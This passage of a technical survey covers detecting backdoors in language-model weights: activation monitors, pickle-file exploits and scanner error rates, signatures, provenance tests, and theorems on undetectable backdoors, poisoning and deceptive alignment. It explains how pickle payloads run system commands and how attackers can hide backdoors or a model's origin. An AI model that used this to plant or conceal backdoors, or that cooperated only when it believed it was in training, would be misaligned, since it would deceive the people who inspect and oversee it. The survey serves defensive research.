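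This rule has a predictable rate of false alarms. If $n$ inputs come from the same source, the last one has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction, and the same chance of a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$. For 1,280 directions, this bound is 2.6% after 100,000 inputs and 0.26% after a million.

In eight of nine groups of backdoored models, the monitor flagged at least 93% of the responses to prompts with the trigger. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower figure to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary text used to set the ranges.

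The method also works to some extent on "unlearned" models, which developers have fine-tuned to suppress certain knowledge. It flagged 91% of responses about Harry Potter in one such model and 95% of responses to harmful requests in another, but only 36% of those about hazardous biology and computer security in a third. Yet removing some of the directions from the third model's activations restored 77% of its original performance on a biology test, so these directions must help suppress the knowledge.

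Zhong and Raghunathan ran three popular chat models on a million conversations to name unknown behaviours. For each direction, a language model summarised the conversations with the most extreme values. Emoji appeared in the summaries of 26 directions for Qwen 2.5, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama 3.1. In a separate behavioural test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen therefore ranked first on both measures, but OLMo and Llama had similar counts despite the large difference in their emoji use.

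The method names behaviours from the conversations, so it can't name one that doesn't appear in them. It can also miss a subject that was in the training data. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of OLMo's fine-tuning data, but none of the summaries for OLMo mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that such data may not have changed the model's behaviour much. An inspector needs a check like their emoji test before concluding that a behaviour occurs.

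### Differences created by the training method

A difference between two models can also come from how it was measured. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found this with crosscoders in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. A crosscoder learns a shared dictionary of concepts from the activations of a base model and its fine-tuned version, with one vector per concept for each model. Researchers had concluded that fine-tuning introduced a concept if its vector for the base model had zero length.

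But the usual training method penalises the length of these vectors and can shrink one to zero while its concept is still present in the base model. In a simplified version, the crosscoder chooses the length $w\ge0$ that minimises

$$(a-w)^2+\lambda w,$$

where $a$ is the concept's true strength and $\lambda$ sets the penalty. The solution is $w=a-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=0.8$, a strength of 1.0 in the fine-tuned model gives a length of 0.6, while a strength of 0.3 in the base model gives zero. The concept then looks new, though fine-tuning only strengthened it.

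The usual method marked 3,176 concepts in Gemma 2 2B as unique to the chat model, but most of them were not. Minder and colleagues then added concepts to the base model's activations to see which brought its predictions closer to the chat model's. The half with the largest differences in length helped no more than the other half. With a training method that doesn't penalise length directly, the half with the largest differences closed 50% of the gap in predictions at the start of an answer, and the other half closed 6%.

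These lengths belong to the crosscoder's vectors, not the models' own weights, so the result applies to static inspection only by analogy. Weight differences have a similar problem because their size also depends on training settings. In Paul's adapters, the norm of $\Delta W$ grew with the number of training steps in much the same way for both reversed objectives. An inspector could infer from a large norm alone that an adapter had trained for a long time, but not whether it had learned to be harmful or unhelpful.

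## Reports from practice: file scanning, tampering and model origin

The checks that model hubs document today are much simpler than the experiments above. They look for malicious code in model files and do not examine what the weights make the model do. Hugging Face runs two scans of its own on uploads, one with the open-source antivirus program ClamAV and one for dangerous instructions in files that use Python's pickle format (Hugging Face, *Pickle Scanning*). Two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog, add their own scans. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compared five widely used hubs and found that only Hugging Face has such scanners built in.

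### Why a weights file can run code

Pickle is Python's standard way to save an object, and for years it was the usual format for models built with PyTorch, the main software library for neural networks. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the object. The instruction GLOBAL imports a function by name, and REDUCE calls it with arguments from the file. An attacker can import "posix.system", which passes commands to the operating system, and call it with a command of their choice. The command runs as soon as someone loads the file, before the model has processed any text, even if the weights in the file are ordinary.

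A scanner can read these instructions without carrying them out. Hugging Face's tool, PickleScan, finds the functions that a file imports and compares them with lists of safe and dangerous ones. The documentation warns that this is "not 100% foolproof".

Files in the safetensors format contain no instructions, so loading one cannot call a function of the uploader's choice. According to Hugging Face, the security firm Trail of Bits has audited the format. PyTorch has a restricted loader that reads pickle files but refuses any function outside a short approved list. It has been the default since late 2024. However, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, found that 219 of 1,426 popular repositories with only pickle files contained a model that this loader rejects. Some libraries turn off the restricted loader so that their models will load.

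Pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers repositories of all ages and relies on file extensions, which can mislead. Qin and colleagues found that 580 of 1,266 files with suspicious extensions but no valid scan result did not need pickle. Newer repositories probably do use pickle less. In *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) credit Hugging Face's automatic conversion tool with many of the switches to safetensors, though most developers ignored its offers to convert their models.

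Safetensors protects only the weights file. Some models also come with Python files that define an unusual architecture, and these run with the user's full privileges if the user sets the option "trust_remote_code". *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 45,000 repositories with custom code on five platforms. Formats that describe a whole model in plain data can also be unsafe. Digregorio and colleagues found six new ways to run malicious code through Keras and Skops, two libraries that describe models in JSON, a text format for data. The loader rebuilds Python objects from that description, so an attacker can sometimes make it rebuild something harmful.

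### False alarms and missed attacks

The functions a file imports are a poor guide to what it does. For example, "getattr" fetches part of an object by name. Models that recognise objects in pictures use it to find one of their own functions, but an attacker can use it to fetch the function that runs system commands. PickleScan flags both uses.

JFrog (2025) analysed all the models that Hugging Face marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning and judged more than 96% of them to be false positives. JFrog sells a competing scanner and so has an interest in this result, but independent evidence supports it. Qin and colleagues manually inspected all 21 files marked "unsafe" in their sample of popular recent repositories and found them all harmless.

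They also built a benchmark of 959 benign and 92 malicious files. The error rates in the table leave out files that a scanner failed to process.

| Scanner | Files processed | Benign files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

DITTO, the team's own scanner, follows the file's instructions without executing the dangerous ones, records how the file would use each imported function, and has a language model judge whether that use is malicious. The verdict depends heavily on which language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano instead of the default, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files.

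Digregorio and colleagues tested Hugging Face's scanners by uploading their own exploits, with the company's permission. Two malicious Skops files were labelled "Safe" because none of the scanners supported that format. PickleScan recognised a malicious pickle file when its name ended in ".pkl" but reported "not a pickle" when the same file ended in ".skops". Such labels can mislead users, since 39 of the 53 practitioners the team surveyed said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with built-in scanners.

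The number of alerts is also a poor measure of the number of attacks. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, based on scans of 4.47 million model versions by April 2025. Without a manual check, nobody can tell how many were malicious.

Even a perfect file scanner would reveal nothing about the behaviour the weights encode. If Khilar saved the backdoored "Quartz ledger:" model in safetensors format, a scanner would correctly report no malicious code, and the backdoor would still work.

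### What hashes and signatures prove

Hashes and signatures address a different threat, that someone changes a model between its release and its use. A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing even one bit almost certainly gives a different string. If the developer publishes the hash on the download page, an attacker who takes over the page can replace both the file and the hash. To guard against this, the developer can sign the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This works as long as the attacker doesn't have the secret key.

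The Open Source Security Foundation has published a standard for signing models, in which the signature covers the hashes of all the files in a model's directory. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), operators still have to set up the signature check that runs when their servers download a model.

A valid signature proves that the key holder signed that exact file, but not that the model is sound. If an attacker poisoned the training data, the developer may sign a backdoored model in good faith, and the signature will still be valid. According to Hugging Face's documentation, signed uploads likewise guarantee a file's origin but not its safety.

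A mismatch doesn't prove that a model is harmful either. Shuffling the neurons of a layer changes the hash but leaves every output the same. Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on smaller hardware, also changes the hash. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that each such transformation requires a new hash and a new signature. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls the problem for quantised models a "verifiability gap". Someone who downloads a third party's quantised copy can't check it against the original developer's signature and has to trust whoever made it.

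### Testing whether two models share an origin

A statistical comparison of weights can show that one model descends from another, which a hash cannot do because fine-tuning also changes the hash. This helps with backdoor detection because an inspector who identifies the base model can subtract its weights, moving from level 1 access to level 2.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test the null hypothesis that the weights of two models are statistically independent,

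$$H_0:\ \theta_1\perp\theta_2.$$

This holds if the models started from separate random weights. Two models still count as independent if they were trained on the same data or if one learned from the other's outputs.

The test relies on the order of neurons in a layer being arbitrary. The usual training methods treat all positions alike, so when two models are trained independently, neuron 500 in one is no more likely to resemble neuron 500 in the other than to resemble any other neuron in that layer. But fine-tuning mostly leaves the base model's neurons recognisable in their original positions.

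For each layer, Zhu and colleagues calculate the cosine similarity between the incoming weights of every neuron in the first model and every neuron in the second. They then find the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. If $\pi(i)$ is the position of the neuron matched to neuron $i$, and $h$ is the number of neurons, the rank correlation between the positions is

$$r=1-\frac{6\sum_i(\pi(i)-i)^2}{h(h^2-1)}.$$

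With five neurons, a matching of 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 has only the last two out of place. The squared differences add up to 2, so $r=1-12/120=0.9$. For a matching of 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, they add up to 26, so $r=-0.3$. Five neurons are too few for a firm conclusion, but a layer of Llama-7B has 11,008. At that size, independent models would produce a correlation of at least 0.05 less than once in a million tries.

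A layer's p-value is the chance, under the null hypothesis, of getting a correlation at least as high as the one observed. Fisher's method combines the p-values of all the layers by adding their logarithms. If each of 32 layers had an unremarkable p-value of 0.2, the combined p-value would be about 0.0015.

Zhu and colleagues applied the test to all 210 pairs among 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values close to zero. Llemma, a mathematics model, was still easy to recognise as a descendant of Llama 2 after training on another 750 billion tokens. For four models unrelated to Llama 2, the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.60.

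The false-positive rate follows from a theorem. If the first model's training treated all neuron positions alike, p-values for independent pairs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 0.01 wrongly flags 1% of them, which would be one or two of the 141 independent pairs. An inspector can avoid nearly all of these false alarms by choosing a far lower threshold, because the p-values for related pairs are so close to zero. The rate of missed pairs has no such guarantee. Many of the 69 related pairs involve Llama 2 and its fine-tunes, so they count as fewer than 69 separate trials.

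Similar training data did not cause a false positive. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same design and data but different starting weights and data order, and the test gave a p-value of 0.82 after 18 billion tokens. Comparing the models' predictions worked less well. Two unrelated models made predictions closer to Llama 2's than Code Llama did, even though Code Llama is based on Llama 2. More elaborate tests of outputs can do better. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes exact tests that don't need the suspect model's weights but do need the original model's training data.

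Anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the weights-only test by shuffling the neurons after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for gated MLPs. It matches the two models' neurons twice, once by the gate and once by the part that the gate multiplies, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Shuffling moves both parts of a neuron together, so the agreement survives. This test also identified every related pair, even after the team retrained one MLP layer from scratch. But it compares the neurons' responses to text, so it requires running both models and isn't static. No theorem guarantees its false-positive rate, although its scores for the 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly, as p-values should be.

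### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

A public accusation in 2025 shows why the null hypothesis matters. On 30 June, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later, an anonymous author called HonestAGI posted a report on GitHub suggesting that Huawei had derived it from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. According to zhangxinyue (2025), the report gave a correlation of 0.927 between the distributions of the two models' attention parameters. The report also cited a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". A former employee claimed that Pangu reused elements of Qwen, according to ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025).

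Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the lab as saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab also said it had made important innovations in the architecture and trained the model on Huawei's own Ascend chips. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports the lab's statement that it had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. HonestAGI's report has since disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder notes that an archived copy remains.

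The correlation of 0.927 means little unless we know how high the correlation usually is between independent models. For example, the spread of the attention weights in four successive layers might be 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 in one model and 2.0, 2.3, 2.9 and 3.2 in another. These made-up lists correlate at 0.99 because both rise with depth, which could easily happen in two unrelated models. A match between individual neurons would be much stronger evidence of a shared origin, since there is no reason for neuron positions to agree between independently trained models.

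The copyright notice is good evidence that Huawei used some of Alibaba's code, which fits Huawei's own account, but it doesn't show where the weights came from. The former employee's claim would matter more if true, but it is one person's statement, and Huawei denies it. The public evidence therefore doesn't establish whether Huawei copied Qwen's weights.

### Malicious models found outside experiments

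The documented cases of malicious models on public hubs involve code in the files. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports two such models, both in PyTorch's format, that the security company ReversingLabs discovered. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) presents a detector that monitors what model files do when they run, and reports four samples of real-world malware. Kellas and colleagues list payloads from earlier discoveries, including "reverse shells", which let an attacker control the computer remotely, and programs that steal passwords. Security companies often call such programs backdoors, but they are unrelated to backdoors that are encoded in the weights and activated by a trigger.

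None of these sources describes static inspection of weights exposing a malicious backdoor in a publicly released model outside an experiment. The file scanners behind most of these discoveries couldn't have found one, so the lack of cases isn't evidence that such backdoors are rare. Microsoft's scanner does look for them, but it does so by running the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, warn that many people often handle an open model, which gives a single person more opportunity to insert a backdoor.

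Some harmful changes to public models are made openly. Casper and colleagues note that developers have fine-tuned thousands of open language models to disable their safeguards, and a search of Hugging Face for "uncensored" brings up many of them.

Static inspection has revealed under-trained tokens in public models and clues to OpenAI's training data in the gpt-oss embedding table. Zhu and colleagues used their weights-only test to confirm that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Meta's Llama 2.

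## Theorems on what a reader of the weights can decide

The lack of confirmed cases leaves open whether a better method could find malicious backdoors in weights. Theorems partly answer this by showing that some questions about a network are easy to answer from its weights, even when testing would take centuries, while others are hard for anyone to answer.

### A unit that random tests would miss

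Take a ReLU unit with $n$ inputs, each between 0 and 1, that computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(x_1+x_2+\dots+x_n-(n-0.1)\bigr).$$

With ten inputs, the unit fires only if they add up to more than 9.9, so every input has to be close to 1. If the inputs are independent and evenly spread, the probability that it fires is $0.1^n/n!$, or about 3 in $10^{17}$ for $n=10$. A tester who tried a million random input vectors per second would wait over a thousand years, on average, for the unit to fire.

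An inspector can tell from the weights, in one step, whether the unit can fire. All the weights are positive, so the sum is largest when every input is 1. That sum is 10, and subtracting 9.9 leaves a result above zero, so the unit fires on that input. If the unit subtracted 10.1 instead, the same calculation would prove that it can never fire. In practice, random tests could not distinguish the two units.

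The calculation is easy because the inputs can vary freely. In a deeper network, a unit's inputs are the outputs of other units, which may not be able to reach their largest values at the same time.

### Why exact answers take so long

A two-layer network is enough to show the problem. Let $x$ be between −1 and 1, and let the first layer compute $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. A unit in the second layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-1.5)$.

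The second-layer unit is dead, but interval bounds cannot show this. The sum of $h_1$ and $h_2$ is $|x|$, which is at most 1, so the unit's input never rises above −0.5. Interval bounds track only the range of each value and do not capture the fact that $h_1$ and $h_2$ are never positive together. Since each ranges from 0 to 1, the bounds allow a sum of 2 and a unit output of 0.5. Any unit that interval bounds do show to be dead really is dead. Later layers start from the inflated ranges. If each layer doubled the excess, ten layers would multiply it by about a thousand.

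An exact test like that of Serra and colleagues considers each unit both on and off, which here means treating $x\ge0$ and $x\le0$ separately. But each ReLU that could be on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 such units can produce up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network with linear limits on its inputs and outputs has any permitted input that gives a permitted output. There is probably no fast method that always works, because such a method would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one.

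Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle consists of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or $c$", where each variable is 0 (false) or 1 (true), and asks whether some assignment satisfies every clause. The expression $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b-c)$ equals 1 if at least one of the three variables is 1, and 0 if none is. Negation is $1-a$. If the network adds up the results for all $n$ clauses, it can output $n$ exactly when the puzzle has a solution. (Further ReLU units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.)

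This is a worst-case result, and a particular network may be much easier. Katz and colleagues built a solver that splits a ReLU into two cases only when it has to. They used it on 45 prototype networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 300 ReLU units, and proved, for example, that a network always outputs "no conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier specialised tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units.

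Language models are much larger than this. The 36-layer Qwen3 has about 442,000 MLP neurons and uses smooth activation functions. An inspector would also have to express "harmful answer" as a precise condition on the outputs, which is much harder than stating a rule about the distance between two aircraft.

### Backdoors that no efficient reader can find

Verification is hard even when nobody is trying to deceive the inspector, and an attacker who controls how a model is produced can make it harder. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key that it can use to get any application approved with a slight alteration.

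Goldwasser and colleagues define two ways in which such a backdoor can be undetectable. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient tester that can only query the model can find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the honestly trained one. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem.

White-box undetectability is much stronger, because the detector $A$ gets the complete description of the model, including all its weights. If $h$ is an honestly trained model and $\tilde h$ a backdoored one, every efficient detector must satisfy

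$$\bigl|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\bigr|\le\delta,$$

where $A(h)=1$ means that the detector flags the model, and $\delta$ is negligible. The detector therefore flags clean and backdoored models almost equally often. Since this holds at every threshold, no efficient detector can have an AUC more than $\delta$ above 0.5.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some networks can hide a backdoor from every efficient reader of their weights. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for models trained with random Fourier features and for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, both of which learn from randomly chosen features. Their black-box result, which concerns detectors that can only query the model, covers any classifier. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a form of white-box undetectability that holds even against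 detectors with unlimited computing power, for a large class of deep feedforward networks.

The white-box results of Goldwasser and colleagues hold only if the attacker controls the random numbers used in training. A client can prevent this by supplying those numbers and checking that the company followed the agreed procedure. This is realistic if the company provides only computing power, but difficult if the client also relies on the company's expertise. Adding random noise to each input can also neutralise a backdoor without finding it, but the client has to know how far the attacker's inputs can differ from ordinary ones.

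### A game about one suspicious input

The defender has better prospects with an easier task. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, assume that the defender sees a particular input while the model is in use and has to decide whether it is the trigger. They define this task as a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from some class. Every function in the class answers 0 or 1.
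2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$, but may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender gets either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender sees the full description of the function and can obtain its answers on random inputs.

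The random trigger is essential. If each function in the class answers 1 on exactly one input, an attacker who could choose both functions after seeing the trigger $x^*$ could make the original function answer 1 on $x^*$ and the backdoored function answer 1 on some other random input. In both cases the defender would see a function that answers 1 at a random place, together with an unrelated input, and could only guess whether the function was the original or the backdoored one.

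With a random trigger, and unlimited computing time for the defender, the best achievable chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor and $d$ is the VC dimension of the class. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers, so it measures how flexible the class is. The defender does well if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. Rare triggers are therefore easier to recognise in this game, because the attacker can change less of the function.

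The defender evaluates the suspect function on a random sample of inputs, learns a new function from the results, and uses it to predict the answer on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises an alarm if most predictions differ from the suspect function's answer on that input. The samples must be small enough that most contain no input on which the backdoor changed the answer.

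Suppose $d=100$ and the backdoor changes one answer in a million. With samples of 200,000 inputs, the chance that a sample contains a changed answer is at most 20%, and a prediction from clean answers is wrong at most 0.05% of the time. With enough votes, the defender loses the game at most about 0.15% of the time. If the backdoor changed one answer in a thousand, the samples could contain only about 200 inputs, and the same calculation would give no guarantee.

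This defence runs the suspect function many times, so it isn't static. The general version also takes exponential time. It becomes efficient if functions in the class can be learned efficiently, but some classes can't be. Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for the class of all Boolean circuits of moderate size, even when given the complete circuit and the trigger. ReLU units can compute "and", "or" and "not", so the result also applies to any class of networks rich enough to include these circuits.

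### Decision trees and the value of structure

Decision trees are an encouraging exception. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time and follows a branch until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. For evenly distributed inputs, Christiano and colleagues give a defence that checks only the depth of the leaf a suspicious input reaches, and flags the input if the leaf is too deep.

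A leaf at depth 30 receives one random input in $2^{30}$, or about one in a billion. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, all the leaves at depth 30 or deeper together receive at most about one random input in a million.

A very rare backdoor, however, requires a deep leaf. If the trigger reaches depth $k$ in the original tree and depth $k^*$ in the backdoored one, at least a share $2^{-(k+k^*)}$ of all inputs reach the same two leaves as the trigger and get different answers from the two trees. For a backdoor that affects at most one input in $2^{60}$, the two depths must therefore add up to at least 60. The trigger is drawn at random after the original tree is fixed, so $k$ is almost certainly below 30, which puts the leaf in the backdoored tree deeper than 30.

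This check takes no longer than running the tree once, and the defender needs no other inputs, reference model or training examples. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it relies on how the function computes its answer, and they know of few others. Networks have no obvious equivalent of leaf depth, and a check for unusual internal values can fail even for simple logical formulas. In one example, every step of a backdoored formula regularly receives every possible combination of values on random inputs, so no step looks unusual. The rare condition becomes visible only when someone rewrites the formula in an equivalent form.

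Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system cooperates only when it recognises signs that it is in training. The analogy is imperfect because those signs are not drawn at random. Learning a replacement function may not help, since a similar learning process produced the deceptive system. They are more hopeful about mechanistic defences and giving the defender records of the training process.

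### Backdoors learned from poisoned data

The undetectability results assume an attacker with considerable control over the model, but many attackers may only be able to add poisoned examples to its training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that these attackers cannot hide the trigger rule the way cryptography hides a key.

The rule $V$ gives 1 for triggers and 0 for all other inputs. It can cover many triggers, such as all sentences in a certain style, so blocking them one by one doesn't help. To plant the backdoor, the attacker labels examples with $V$ and trains a model on them. If this works, the model produces the planted response on new triggers and rarely on other inputs, so its response to an input shows whether that input is a trigger. The attacker's training procedure has therefore learned $V$ from examples.

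A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and get an equally accurate copy of the rule. Poisoning can therefore plant only rules that are feasible to learn, and the defender can reconstruct any of them. A secret key doesn't change this, because the defender can read the key if it is in the input, and otherwise the key can influence the model only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Two rules applied to lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. One checked whether the number in a secret position was at least 512. The other used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers and is very hard to learn by ordinary training. Three more rules came from published attacks on text. The table shows accuracies with 10,000 triggers, where guessing would score 0.5. The first two rows give the range over the four models, and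 the other rows give averages.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's copy |
|---|---|---|
| One number in a secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Secret weighted sum | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |
| Sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Statistical pattern of words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

For the weighted sum, the attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly. They had memorised many of these examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

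These results fit the theory but are only a weak test of it. The attacker and the defender fine-tuned the same base model on the same number of examples, so one would expect them to succeed and fail together regardless of the theory.

The most important assumption for static inspection is that the defender already has labelled triggers. Someone with thousands of them has already discovered the backdoor. In the proof, the defender trains a new model from these examples and never uses the suspect model's weights. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights does not by itself provide representative triggers, and that reconstructing a rule is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists.

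Kaneko addressed this gap in an experiment that used an existing trigger-inversion method to propose inputs and labelled them by the suspect model's own responses. The triggers required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels, and with three to eight it needed roughly three times as many. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. A defender can thus start from the suspect model alone if the trigger rule is fairly simple, but has to run the model.

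The theorem also requires the rule to enter training only through the labels, with training inputs drawn from the same distribution on which the attacker later uses the backdoor. It excludes inputs optimised to carry hidden information, tampering with random numbers and direct changes to the weights. These exclusions are reasonable for an attacker who can only add ordinary mislabelled examples to somebody else's dataset, but much less safe for a finished model from a stranger, who could have used any of these methods. Kaneko lists one published method that writes a backdoor directly into a transformer's weights. The method is claimed to prevent testers from bringing out the hidden behaviour, which is different from making the weights look ordinary.

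### Estimating rare outputs from structure

Even without an attacker, a model may do something harmful on very rare inputs. Searching can prove that such inputs exist, but as *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out, the space of inputs may be too large to search thoroughly. The paper is from the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues did their work on backdoors. The center wants to analyse a model's structure to estimate how often it would produce a harmful output.

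ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how this could work. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the structure of the model shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, whereas waiting for a catastrophe would take about $10^{18}$. But if the conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, so the estimate depends on getting the structure right.

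The first results on language models favoured methods that run the model. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared several estimators on small transformers. Two used importance sampling, which draws the inputs likely to cause the rare output more often than usual and then corrects for this. An input that is 1,000 times as common in the sample as in ordinary text counts for a thousandth as much. Another estimator extrapolated from the model's internal activations.

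In two sets of results, each averaged over eight kinds of input, the extrapolation method had errors of 3.8 and 4.9. The importance-sampling methods had errors between 2.2 and 3.3, and the best constant guess had errors of 6.5 and 6.9. According to a summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods with access to the model's internals still beat plain sampling. A later study of trained transformers, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), also uses sampling, but of activations instead of text.

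ARC then turned to simpler networks, which it could analyze without running them on sample inputs. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study MLPs with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their algorithm calculates how each layer changes the distribution of values. For instance, if $z$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.40$. A unit in the next layer that adds 0.5 times one such output and subtracts 0.2 times another has an average input of 0.12.

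In deeper layers the values are correlated and no longer normally distributed. The algorithm therefore also tracks their covariances and higher-order statistics called cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one. Tracking more of them gives better estimates in wide networks but takes more computation.

For networks with 256 units per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, their error was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues prove that their approach beats sampling at any fixed depth if the network is wide enough, but it is not known whether any such method can match sampling as depth grows.

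The advantage is largest for rare events. In one test, the event was that an output unit's input exceeded 3. The algorithm estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples would take. That many samples would usually contain no such event. The algorithm remained better than the alternatives for probabilities down to about one in 57 million.

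These are static estimates in the strict sense, but they don't yet apply to trained models because training gives the weights structure that the algorithm does not account for. Wu and colleagues expect that an estimator for trained networks, or for networks chosen by an adversary, will probably need information about how the weights were produced.

ARC's broader conjecture, the matching sampling principle, makes this need explicit. In one version, the estimator gets the weights and an "explanation" of their structure, which another algorithm builds while the model trains. The explanation could be as large as the model and unintelligible to people. The conjecture is that, given the explanation, the estimator does at least as well as random sampling in the same time, on average over a range of questions. By late 2025, ARC had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer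 in which only the last layer is trained. Even if the conjecture is true, an inspector who downloads a finished checkpoint would not have the explanation.

### Which limits depend on an attacker

Exact verification is hard whether or not anyone intended it to be. This applies to every method that must always give the right answer, whether it reads the weights, runs the model or does both. An inspector can avoid the difficulty by using a method that can return "undecided", such as interval bounds, or by working with networks that happen to be easy to verify.

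The lack of a specification limits every method too. If two plausible functions differ on one input, no amount of computing power is enough to determine which one the developer intended.

The cryptographic limits apply only if someone has made the model to deceive the inspector. They don't prevent an inspector from finding accidental faults such as under-trained tokens. They also matter less to a company inspecting a model it trained itself, since it can control the random numbers and protect the weights from tampering.

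No theorem in this section guarantees that data poisoning can be detected from the weights, though Khilar recovered trigger words from weight differences in small poisoned models. None of the white-box undetectability theorems covers a transformer trained in the usual way, so a reliable static detector for poisoned language models remains possible in principle. A clean result from such a detector would not rule out a backdoor that someone had put into the weights without poisoning the training data.

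## The same models examined both ways

A clean result from a behavioural test doesn't rule out a backdoor either, but it does limit how often the model can fail. Suppose a model fails on a share $p$ of some population of prompts. The chance that it passes $n$ independent tests from that population is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

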